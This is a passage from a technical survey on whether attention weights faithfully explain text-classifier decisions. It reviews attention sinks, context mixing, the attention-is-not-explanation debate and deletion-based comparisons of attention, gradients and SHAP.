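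Other work also suggests that sinks depend little on meaning. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) found that the sink's value vector varies much less than those of other tokens. In diffusion language models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right, the sinks move. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), these sinks often fall on mask tokens or white space, and the sink consistently has the smallest norm.

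Some evidence suggests that sinks do more than absorb spare attention. *Attention Sinks* (2025) constructs a two-layer model in which every token after [SEP] attends to [SEP]. The value vector of [SEP] adds the same component to each of these tokens, and the second layer uses that component as a tag to select which tokens to average. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis in which the sink encodes global information that shapes the model's output. If classifiers use sinks in this way, not all attention to [SEP] is wasted, but it still would not show which word drove the decision.

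### Models designed to avoid sinks

In some newer models, a head can contribute nothing without putting its attention on a sink token. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a gate that multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the receiving token. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer it fell from 83% to 4%.

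The gate removes much of the attention on uninformative tokens, but the attention weights don't include the gate's value. A gated head can put 0.90 of its attention on "film" and then multiply the result by 0.01. In an ungated model, a large weight on the sink would have suggested that the head was inactive. Interpreting attention in a gated model therefore requires the gate values as well.

Gated attention is now in production models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes its use in Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Only 24 of the model's 93 layers use gated attention over the whole text. The other 69 carry information forward in a fixed-size memory, so they have no softmax weights to inspect. In the paper's own tests, on models with about one million parameters, gating did not reproduce the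 published reduction in attention sinks. Changing the training objective removed almost all of the sink without changing the architecture. Models this small can't settle what happens in large ones, but the result suggests that sinks depend on training as well as design.

Another approach gives each head a learned sink outside the text. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested this and found that the learned sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, while other heads continued to use the first token as a sink. The final design omits it. A classifier built on a recent model may therefore still have sinks, and its developer has to check for them.

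### Context mixing and residual connections

In higher layers, the vector at a word's position also contains information from other words. In the text "not dull at all", for example, the vector at "dull" may include information from "not" by the middle layers, so ranking words by attention would count the negation toward "dull" as well.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, estimated how much mixing occurs in pre-trained BERT. For each position and layer, they measured how strongly the vector responds to small changes in each input token, then divided each response by their total. Across 408 sentence pairs, the median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last, with other tokens accounting for the rest.

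The pairs averaged 58 tokens, so 10.7% is still well above an equal share of about 2%. In the last two layers, the word at the position was still the largest single influence for about 70% of tokens. Brunner and colleagues also identified the original word from the last layer's vector in 93% of cases, by applying a learned linear transformation and finding the closest input token in the same text. A vector can therefore identify its word even when it contains mostly context.

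Most of the added information came from nearby words, so high attention to a position may be better evidence about a phrase than about a single word. But [CLS], which a classifier's label depends on, did not follow this pattern. The percentages also come from gradients in a model without fine-tuning, so they may not hold for a particular classifier.

Residual connections cause a different problem because they carry information past the attention weights. Suppose the [CLS] vector enters the last layer with information that contributes −2.0 to the score, and the last layer's attention adds +0.1. Ranking words by the last layer's attention weights explains only the +0.1, but the classifier assigns a negative label because of the −2.0. Real models don't split the score so neatly, because they also normalise the vectors and pass them through feed-forward networks. Even so, attention weights are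 shares of what a layer adds, and they don't show how large that addition is compared with the existing vector.

### Different weights with the same output

Brunner and colleagues proved that many different sets of attention weights can give exactly the same output for a long text. For example, if three words have value vectors that are single numbers, 1, 2 and 3, then weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 also give 2. The second word gets the most attention in the first case and the least in the second, but later layers receive the same input in both.

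When a text has more tokens than the value vectors have independent directions, different attention weights can produce the same output, so the weights are not identifiable from the output. BERT's heads use value vectors with 64 numbers. With n tokens, there are at least n − 64 independent ways to change a row of weights without changing the head's output. Requiring the new weights to sum to 1 removes one of these, which leaves at least 135 for a text of 200 tokens. The new weights must also be positive, but softmax makes every original weight greater than 0, so small enough changes are usually possible.

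Brunner and colleagues addressed this by proposing effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that has no influence on the head's output. If A is the matrix of attention weights and T contains the transformed value vectors, they split A into A∥ + A⊥, where A∥T = 0. Only A⊥, the effective attention, affects the output. In the example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. These numbers don't sum to 1, and in other cases some can be negative.

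In BERT, raw and effective attention were identical for texts under 64 tokens and diverged as texts became longer. The raw attention peaks on [SEP] in the middle layers and on punctuation between layers 10 and 12 disappeared in effective attention. This is further evidence that much of the attention to these tokens has no effect on the output.

*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version in which each row still sums to 1. In the example, it gives every word 1/3, while the original version ranks the third word first. Both reproduce the output of 2. Brunner and colleagues had considered keeping the sum at 1 but decided against it because the result can again include a part that doesn't affect the output. The mathematics therefore doesn't determine a single corrected ranking.

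The practical importance of the result can also be disputed. The alternative weights are mathematically possible, but a trained head computes only one set for a given text. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) uses a stricter definition, under which alternative weights count only if the head could produce them from its queries and keys. Kobayashi and colleagues object that effective attention depends on text length and treats each part of the weights as either cancelled or not, while vector lengths also capture partial cancellation. For a single sentence from a film review, usually well under 64 tokens, effective attention may be the same as the original weights, and [SEP] can still have a high weight and a short vector.

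## What happens to the prediction when the attention weights are changed?

In 2019, several groups overwrote the attention weights in trained classifiers and recorded how much the output changed, to test how easily different weights can lead to the same prediction. If a classifier gives the same answer after its attention moves from "dull" to "was", the original weight on "dull" looks like a poor explanation of that answer.

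Most of these classifiers were bidirectional LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, not Transformers. A bidirectional LSTM reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector, called a hidden state, at each word. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, and the output layer receives the weighted sum. Each text therefore has one row of weights, with no need to combine weights across heads or layers, and a researcher can replace that row without changing the rest of the model.

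### Shuffled weights and searched-for weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained LSTMs on seven datasets with two labels each, including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries, and also tested question answering and sentence pairs. They first ranked words by attention weight and compared that ranking with two others, one by gradient-based score and one by how much deleting each word changed the prediction. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.40 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

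The table gives the average τ for six of the datasets. Where it shows a range, the range spans the values for the two labels. The last column is for a simpler model that has the same kind of attention layer but processes each word's vector separately, without mixing in context.

| Dataset | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and deletion, LSTM | Attention and gradient, no context |
|---|---|---|---|
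| SST (film review sentences) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes (discharge summaries) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anemia (discharge summaries) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

Attention weights agree with gradients much more closely when the model encodes each word without its context. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM weakens this agreement because each hidden state can contain information from every word in the text, while a heat-map assigns that state's attention weight to one word.

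Long texts contain many irrelevant words, which are ranked arbitrarily and could lower the rank correlation τ. Jain and Wallace accept this, but point out that gradients and deletion effects generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. Later work weakens that comparison. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a 2022 survey by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, reports that Neely and colleagues found only slight agreement among several popular explanation methods and concluded that agreement should not be used as a test at all. The low correlation between attention and deletion effects is harder to dismiss, because deletion directly measures a word's effect on the output.

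Jain and Wallace then shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the classifier's output. In many texts the change was small, even though one word had originally received most of the attention weight.

"Attention Is Not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the classifier's output by at most 0.01. It measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights placed on entirely different words. Moving from weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two words to 0.1 and 0.9 gives a JSD of 0.37. For many texts, the search found weights whose JSD from the originals was close to the maximum.

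"Attention is not Explanation" gives the example of a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The LSTM attended mainly to "waste" and output 0.01, a confident negative label. The output was still 0.01 with alternative weights that favoured "was", and randomly shuffling the weights changed it by a median of only 0.006.

Texts that the classifier labelled as diabetes were an exception. Changing the attention weights on these texts often changed the output a lot, probably because a few words are very reliable signs of the diagnosis. Attention may therefore be more informative when a label depends on a few decisive words than when evidence is spread through the text.

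### Removing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran an easier test of whether attention identifies the important hidden states, leaving aside whether those states correspond to words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and ran the output layer again. The datasets were questions sorted into ten topics and three collections of reviews with five or ten possible ratings.

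One experiment used recurrent models that attend first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. It compared removing the most attended sentence with removing a random other one. Removing the most attended sentence usually had the larger effect, which is some support for the view that attention indicates importance. But in just 7.6% to 12.2% of texts, depending on the dataset, removing that sentence changed the label and removing the random one did not. In 84.2% to 89.6%, neither removal changed the label. Redundancy probably explains part of this, because several sentences in a text can each be enough to identify its topic, as in a question about sport.

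The next test removed items one after another, in ranked order, until the label changed. A good ranking puts the most influential items first, so it should need few removals. The test compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to each attention weight. This gradient measures how much the probability would change if the item received slightly more attention.

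The two orders differ in the toy classifier. The attention order starts with [SEP], and the label becomes positive only after "dull" is also removed. The gradient order starts with "dull" because its value vector has the strongest effect in the negative direction. Removing it alone makes the label positive.

Serrano and Smith tested 16 models that mix context into the hidden states. In every model, the gradient order needed fewer removals to change the decision than the attention order did at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In ten of the models, it needed fewer for more than half of the test texts. Neither order is guaranteed to find the smallest possible set, but these results show that the attention order often misses a smaller one.

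The number of removals needed to change the label also depended on how widely the model mixes information between words. Recurrent models with attention over all the words often kept their label until most of the items were gone. Models that mix in only nearby words changed label sooner, and models with no mixing changed soonest. In the models with no mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. These results fit Jain and Wallace's suspicion about context.

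### Uniform weights, random seeds and trained alternatives

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace had searched for. Jain and Wallace had chosen these separately for each text, without changing the parts of the model that compute attention weights, so no single trained model had produced them all. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, added that nobody would ever see such weights as an explanation, since the model doesn't produce them. Their own experiments showed that a developer can train a model whose actual attention weights mislead readers about which words it uses.

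Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In the first, they trained the same LSTM with all attention weights fixed at an equal value. On the two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification performance, only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They excluded both datasets from the dispute, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

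However, a model that could have learned to do without attention may still use it. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) tested this with a recurrent classifier of IMDB reviews in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*. Training with equal attention weights from the start lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, while imposing equal weights on a model already trained with attention lowered it by 6.3 points. The first drop measures how much this type of classifier needs attention, and the second how much a particular trained classifier relies on it.

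In the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how much attention weights ordinarily vary by training eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights stayed similar on SST but varied widely on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, so finding a very different set of weights is less remarkable for those summaries.

For the third test, they trained complete models to copy the original's predictions while making their attention weights as different from the original's as possible. A setting controls how strongly training rewards this difference in weights. The table gives F1 scores at one fairly strong setting.

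| Dataset | Original LSTM | Equal weights | Trained alternative | JSD between alternative and original weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.646 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.576 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.623 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.615 |

Copies trained with no reward for being different had weights with an average JSD of only 0.04 to 0.10 from the originals. The alternatives in the table are therefore far outside the usual range, but three of the four classify about as well as the original. On the diabetes dataset, a weaker setting kept the F1 score at 0.775 with a JSD of 0.409. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that the weights are easy to manipulate, though less so than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested.

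The fourth test checks whether the weights are useful outside the LSTM. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processes each word separately, then combines the words using fixed weights from another source.

| Dataset | Equal weights | Weights it learned itself | Original LSTM's weights | Trained alternative's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
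| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. It did badly with the alternative model's weights on three datasets, even though the alternative model itself classified well on two of them. This is probably because an LSTM can carry the meaning of "dull" to the hidden state at "was" and then attend to "was", but a weight on "was" doesn't help a network that sees only the word itself.

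The original weights thus tend to favour words that are informative about the label by themselves. This doesn't prove that the original LSTM relied on those words, because a good list of sentiment words would also help the simple network.

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, provide evidence that fits this account. They estimated how much information each hidden state carries about the output. Even in LSTMs trained to have unusual attention weights, the informative hidden states still tended to receive higher weights. When the weights were close together, they did not rank hidden states reliably. Like Serrano and Smith's, these findings concern hidden states, so they do not show which words supplied the information.

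### "An explanation" or "the explanation"

Jain and Wallace reason that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the same negative label, so if both sets of weights give an output of 0.01, a heat map that highlights "waste" is misleading. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so a second explanation doesn't make the first false.

Part of the disagreement is about what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter say several explanations can coexist if the aim is a plausible account of the decision, but they agree that finding very different weights for the same prediction is a serious problem if the aim is a faithful account. Jain and Wallace would prefer the model to highlight all the reasons for a decision, but they allow that some people may be satisfied with an explanation that gives sufficient reasons and leaves out others.

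Even for faithfulness, finding other weights that give the same output proves little. Many sets of weights can do so, as in BERT's heads, especially when a classifier has two labels and reduces an IMDB review, 179 tokens on average, to a single number. The relevant measure is how much the weight on a particular word can change before the output changes.

Two classifiers could both give "film", "was" and "dull" attention weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The table lists the effect of each hidden state on the score.

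| | film | was | dull | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 1.0 | 0 | −6.0 | −2.80 |
| Second classifier | −2.8 | −2.7 | −2.9 | −2.82 |

In the first classifier, weights of 0, 0.53 and 0.47 also give a score of −2.8, so the original weights are not unique. But any weights that give this score must put between 0.47 and 0.54 on "dull", so the alternatives are no reason to doubt what the original weights indicate about that word. Shuffling the weights can move the score as far as −0.7.

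In the second classifier, the score stays between −2.9 and −2.7 whatever the attention weights are, so the weights explain almost nothing about the decision. The word "dull" may still be the whole reason for the negative label, because the LSTM could have copied its meaning to the other two positions before the attention layer. Deleting "dull" from the text, unlike changing its attention weight, would reveal this.

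A third possibility is that two words are redundant, as in the review that calls a film both "dull" and "boring". If their hidden states have equal effects, all the attention can move from one to the other without changing the score. Wiegreffe and Pinter's phrase best describes this case, in which each set of weights highlights one real reason and omits the other.

Finding one alternative set of weights that gives nearly the same prediction doesn't show whether most other sets would too. Random shuffling is more informative, because if most shuffles barely change the prediction, that suggests the weights hardly matter for that text. Jain and Wallace's shuffling results are therefore stronger evidence against using attention to explain predictions than the more famous alternative weights they found by searching.

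Models trained to reach the same labels with different attention weights show that a dataset and a model design don't determine which words get attention, so a keyword list from one trained model may not be a stable description of the corpus. But each alternative is a different model, and it may have reached those labels in a different way. Bibal and colleagues trace the dispute partly to this point. They cite Jacovi and Goldberg's view that Jain and Wallace compare explanations of similar decisions, while Wiegreffe and Pinter's criticism rests on assumptions about the model that produces those explanations.

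### Tying hidden states to their words

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, found that many LSTM classifiers resemble the second classifier in the table. They passed each hidden state through the output layer alone, as if it had all the attention. On AG News, a single hidden state gave the correct label an average probability of 0.887, where 0.5 would be neutral. Because most positions give the same label on their own, moving attention between them can't change the prediction much.

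Their remedy was to keep each hidden state closer to its own word. One version, called tying, penalizes the distance between each hidden state and the vector of the word at that position during training. Another also trains the LSTM to predict masked words, as in BERT's pre-training. With tying, the average probability from a single hidden state fell to 0.615 on AG News.

The next table shows the effect of replacing the trained weights with equal or shuffled ones. All numbers are F1 scores in percentage points.

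| Dataset | Standard LSTM | Loss, equal weights | Loss, shuffled | Tied LSTM | Loss, equal weights | Loss, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 7.0 | 18.0 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 3.3 | 14.6 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 10.0 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 56.2 | 43.3 |

Tying lowered F1 by about one point, but it made the predictions depend much more on the attention weights and kept more information about each word in its hidden state. Both changes make it more reasonable to interpret a weight as applying to a particular word. The experiments do not fully test faithfulness, because they changed weights but did not delete words. Tutek and Šnajder also define a faithful set of weights partly by whether it favours words that a human reader considers relevant, which is closer to plausibility.

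Bibal and colleagues describe other fixes with the same aim. Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs to have more distinct hidden states, and reported more faithful and more plausible explanations. Making the weights sparse, so that only a few words get attention, seems less promising, because Meister and colleagues found that it reduced agreement between attention and other explanation methods.

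Vashishth and colleagues offer another reason why changing the weights has so little effect in these classifiers. Before the softmax, a hidden state's attention score depends only on that hidden state and parameters that are the same for every text. They argue that the weight therefore acts as a gate that lets information through, and doesn't reflect the model's reasoning. In tasks with two texts, such as answering a question about a passage, the score also depends on the other text. Shuffling the weights lowered one recurrent model's accuracy by 41.0 points on sentence pairs, compared with 0.9 to 7.8 points on four single-text datasets.

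The tasks clearly differ, but the argument about gates is less convincing, because a gate that lets "dull" through and blocks "film" still affects the decision.

The same researchers asked annotators whether the three most attended words in IMDB reviews were relevant to the prediction. The annotators judged them relevant in 84% of reviews with the original weights and 12% with shuffled weights. The classifier was correct on 91% of reviews with the original weights and 84% with shuffled weights. Most of the correct labels evidently did not require high attention to words that annotators found relevant.

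### From recurrent networks to Transformers

In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Bastings and Filippova note that the debate mostly concerns simple LSTM classifiers with one attention mechanism. Serrano and Smith had warned that other kinds of attention, including the kind in Transformers, might behave differently. Bibal and colleagues found that researchers continued to use different tasks and models, which makes their conclusions hard to compare. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) expected no quick resolution. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra's survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), since extended to papers from 2025, still describes the question as a debate.

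The reasoning behind these experiments applies to any model with attention. The existence of other weights that produce the same output is not enough alone to discredit the model's actual weights as an explanation. In Transformers too, the representation at each position mixes in information from other words, so the weight on a position doesn't necessarily reflect the importance of the word there.

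The size of these effects in LSTM classifiers doesn't carry over to Transformers. In the LSTM classifiers, information moves between words before it reaches the attention layer, and all of it then passes through that layer. In a Transformer, information moves between tokens through attention itself, so changing the weights in every layer should disrupt the prediction much more than in an LSTM. Changing the weights in only the last layer might have little effect even if the words are important, because the residual connection also carries information from earlier layers.

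Tutek and Šnajder's preliminary results with deeper LSTMs also suggest that changing only the final attention weights can be misleading. On IMDB, shuffling the weights lowered the score by 13.4 points with one LSTM layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. The extra layers gave the model more opportunity to spread information before the attention layer.

Recent evidence from Transformers is less direct because it comes from an experiment that did not alter the weights. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a generative model told not to use a certain word. On prompts where the model was otherwise very likely to use the word, average attention to it was 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when the model avoided it. Attention to the words "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. Averaging over heads and layers could hide an important head. Still, nearly the same attention accompanied opposite outcomes,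 the reverse of Jain and Wallace's result.

*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) revisited equal and searched-for weights using its corrected version of attention, which removes the part that can't affect a head's output. For classification, the corrected weights were often close to equal, which the paper suggests may be why equal weights had worked well on some datasets.

Vashishth and colleagues had earlier run the closest repetition of this experiment on a Transformer classifier. They fine-tuned BERT and shuffled its attention weights in a growing number of layers. Accuracy fell substantially, even on the single-text task where shuffling had little effect on recurrent models. BERT clearly depends on its attention weights, but the most attended words may not drive its decisions. Shuffling also moves attention from the separator token [SEP] to ordinary words, so heads that had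 been almost inactive would start adding unwanted information, which could reduce accuracy on its own.

The effect of changing attention weights also depends on the layer. *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing* (2019) gave pre-trained BERT equal attention weights in one layer at a time, and measured how well that layer's vectors predicted recordings of people's brain activity. Equal weights made predictions worse for most of the deep layers, but improved them for the shallow layers on passages of up to 25 words. Predicting brain activity is very different from classifying text, but the result suggests that findings from one layer of BERT may not hold for the others, a problem that doesn't arise in classifiers with a single attention layer.

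## Does attention find the driving words as well as other methods do?

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova argue that researchers who want to know which words mattered should use saliency methods instead of attention, because saliency methods directly score each input token by its effect on the output. They found that papers often leave the purpose of an attention-based explanation unclear. When papers state or imply a purpose, it is usually to find the tokens most relevant to a prediction, and the implied reader is a model developer. Attention also gives each token a weight, but Bastings and Filippova call this a coincidence and see "no compelling reasons" to prefer attention.

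Their argument is about what each method measures, but a method designed to measure the right thing can still measure it badly. For example, a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a word's vector, which may differ a lot from the effect of deleting the word. Experiments are needed to show whether attention gives a worse ranking in practice.

### Scoring a ranking by deletion

In *ERASER* (2019), DeYoung and colleagues collected seven datasets in which annotators had marked the passages that support each label. They proposed metrics for agreement with those marks and separate metrics for faithfulness. Two common faithfulness metrics are comprehensiveness, which removes the top-ranked tokens, and sufficiency, which keeps only those tokens. Eggen and colleagues use these averaged versions:

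Comprehensiveness = 1/(|B| + 1) × Σ [f(x) − f(x without r_b)]

Sufficiency = 1/(|B| + 1) × Σ [f(x) − f(r_b)]

Here f(x) is the probability of the predicted label for text x, and r_b is the top-ranked b% of the tokens. The sum runs over a set B of percentages (0, 10, 20 and 50 in the experiments), and |B| is the size of that set. A mask token replaces whatever the test removes. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness, because removing the important words lowers the probability, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those words nearly preserves it.

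The toy classifier illustrates both metrics for a single top-ranked token. Suppose the logistic function turns the classifier's score of −0.52 into a probability of 0.63 for the negative label.

| Top-ranked token | Probability after removing it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only this token | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.95 | −0.33 |
| [SEP] | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

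Ranking all tokens by attention weight puts [SEP] first and fails both tests, but when the special tokens are dropped, "dull" comes first and the ranking passes both. A comparison of methods can therefore depend on whether special tokens are included, a choice unrelated to the methods themselves.

The flip rate, a simpler measure, is the share of texts for which deleting the top-ranked token changes the predicted label. It ignores all the other tokens and any change in probability that doesn't change the label. Another measure is the fraction of tokens that a researcher has to delete, in ranked order, before the label changes. This resembles Serrano and Smith's removal test, but it involves deleting words from the input instead of zeroing attention weights.

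### Integrated gradients

Gradient times input, one of the simplest saliency methods, uses the slope of the output at the actual input. This can fail when the output has levelled off. Suppose the probability of a negative label rises steadily as the vector for "dull" grows from zero to half strength, then stays at 1. At full strength the slope is 0, so "dull" gets a score of 0 even though it produced the whole prediction.

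Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the slope along a path from a blank text to the real one:

IGₜ = (xₜ − x′ₜ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ₜf(x′ + a(x − x′)) da

where xₜ is the vector of token t, x′ₜ is the vector of a placeholder, and a runs from 0 to 1. In the example, the slope is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 1 and "dull" gets full credit. In practice a program computes the gradient at a limited number of points. Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions*, give 50 steps as an example. With enough steps, the scores of all the tokens add up to the difference between the output for the real text and the output for the blank one.

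That property makes the scores easy to interpret as shares, but the shares depend on the classifier's output for a blank text. The token with the largest share also isn't necessarily the one whose deletion has the largest effect.

### Attention against gradients, LIME and deletion

Early comparisons favoured gradients. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020), Atanasova and colleagues compared groups of explanation methods on three tasks and three model designs. Atanasova later wrote in *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022) that the main finding was the superiority of gradient-based methods across tasks and models. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Chrysostomou and Aletras cite the same study as evidence that gradients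 usually beat simple stand-in models such as LIME, but this does not show that gradients beat attention.

Chrysostomou and Aletras did include attention. They trained several kinds of classifier on film reviews, tweets, news and hospital notes, then deleted words in ranked order until the label changed. The table averages their published figures over five datasets and two designs of attention layer, and lower numbers are better.

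| Ranking | Fraction deleted, LSTM | Fraction deleted, BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Effect of deleting each word alone | 0.42 | 0.44 |

For the LSTM, every alternative beats attention by a wide margin. For BERT, gradient times input is the worst of the five methods, and integrated gradients beats attention by only 0.04. Evidence from recurrent networks that favors gradient methods may therefore not apply to Transformers. The attention weights come from a separate layer that Chrysostomou and Aletras placed on top of BERT, so the figures don't directly measure BERT's own 144 heads.

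Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak (2026), in *Reading Why*, tested a Transformer's own attention. Their classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. The model is small, with two layers of two heads each. It was trained only on this task and labels 76.6% of test pairs correctly. For each of 1,000 test pairs, they ranked all tokens, including punctuation and the separator between the sentences. Their attention ranking orders tokens by the attention each one receives, averaged over layers and heads.

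| Ranking | Labels flipped by deleting the top token | Labels flipped by deleting the five lowest | Agreement with human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of deleting each token alone | 55% | 0.3% | 0.50 |
| Attention times gradient | 40% | 3.6% | 0.55 |
| Attention | 34% | 5.2% | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 31% | 10.3% | 0.47 |
| Gradient times input | 14% | 28.9% | 0.40 |
| Random | 5–6% | 19–20% | 0.35 |

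Attention is far better than chance at finding a token whose deletion changes the label, and about as good as integrated gradients, since the three-point gap between them is within the uncertainty from retraining. In about 55% of the pairs, at least one single-token deletion changes the label, but deleting the most attended token does so in only 61% of those. In the other 45%, no single deletion changes the label, so no ranking method could find such a token.

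Gradient times input does so badly that its five lowest-ranked tokens matter more than five random ones. But the best ranking method for one architecture can be a poor choice for another. Tongloy and colleagues also built a Transformer of the same size from different mathematical operations, and in that model gradient times input flipped 43% of labels while attention flipped 31%.

The largest recent comparison, *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), ranked the methods in a similar order. It tested 13 methods on fine-tuned BERT, its variant RoBERTa, and two models that also process page layout or images. The tasks were classifying documents, labelling words in forms and receipts, and answering questions about documents. On average across the faithfulness metrics, the top four methods were occlusion, raw attention, ablation of single features and integrated gradients. Occlusion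 masks a sliding window of eight tokens and records the change in the output. The simplest gradient methods, including gradient times input, ranked lowest on most metrics.

Attention's results varied between metrics, and many differences in rank were not statistically significant. The averages also combine text classifiers with models that take images as input. Still, methods that remove words rank first, attention is close to integrated gradients, and gradient times input ranks last. This ordering agrees with the BERT results from 2021 and with those from Tongloy and colleagues' small Transformer.

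### Attention times gradient

In both tables above, multiplying attention by a gradient improved on attention alone. This is the gradient with respect to each attention weight, which Serrano and Smith also used, and not the one in gradient times input. Chefer, Gur and Wolf developed an influential method of this kind in 2021. For each head, it computes

(A ⊙ ∂P/∂A)⁺

where A is the matrix of attention weights, P is the output for the label, ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry, and the plus sign replaces negative results with 0. The method then averages over heads and combines the layers. Tongloy and colleagues used a shorter version that adds up the layers without tracing scores from one to the next.

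The toy classifier shows the reason for the improvement. Its score is Σ αₜuₜ, so the gradient with respect to the weight αₜ is uₜ, the effect of the token's value vector. Multiplying the weight by this gradient gives αₜuₜ, the token's contribution. For the negative label the signs reverse, so "dull" gets 0.60, [SEP] gets 0, and the small positive contributions of "the" and "film" turn negative and are set to 0. The gradient thus supplies the information about value vectors that attention weights lack. Because negative results are set to 0, the ranking omits words that counted against the label.

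Eggen and colleagues measured the improvement on BERT models fine-tuned for three datasets. They compared attention from [CLS], averaged over all layers and heads, with the same weights multiplied by their positive gradients. They also tested SHAP, which masks many groups of words to estimate each word's Shapley value for the classifier's output. The table gives each method's comprehensiveness.

| Dataset | Random | Attention | Attention times gradient | SHAP |
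|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.070 | 0.134 | 0.227 | 0.219 |
| IMDB | 0.039 | 0.133 | 0.236 | 0.178 |
| AG News | 0.020 | 0.087 | 0.144 | 0.163 |

Attention again beats random ranking everywhere, and SHAP beats attention. Attention times gradient roughly matches SHAP on SST-2, does better than it on IMDB and does worse on AG News. It does less well on IMDB when measured by sufficiency, scoring 0.208 to SHAP's 0.179.

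Adding the gradient accounts for 46% to 59% of the combined method's advantage over random ranking on these three datasets, but only about a sixth in Tongloy and colleagues' flip rates. This calculation credits attention with everything it can achieve alone, although a gradient alone might achieve much of the same. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested this on BERT. Ranking by the gradient of each attention weight, without the weight itself, required deleting 0.52 of the tokens, the same as ranking by the product of the two. Including the weight raised the flip rate only from 5.2% to 5.7%. Eggen and colleagues say that the attribution in their method comes primarily from the gradients.

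The choice of row matters too. Grad-SAM, an earlier method, also multiplies attention by positive gradients but sums over every receiving token instead of only [CLS]. Its comprehensiveness on IMDB was 0.115, lower than the 0.133 for plain attention from [CLS].

### Learned combinations

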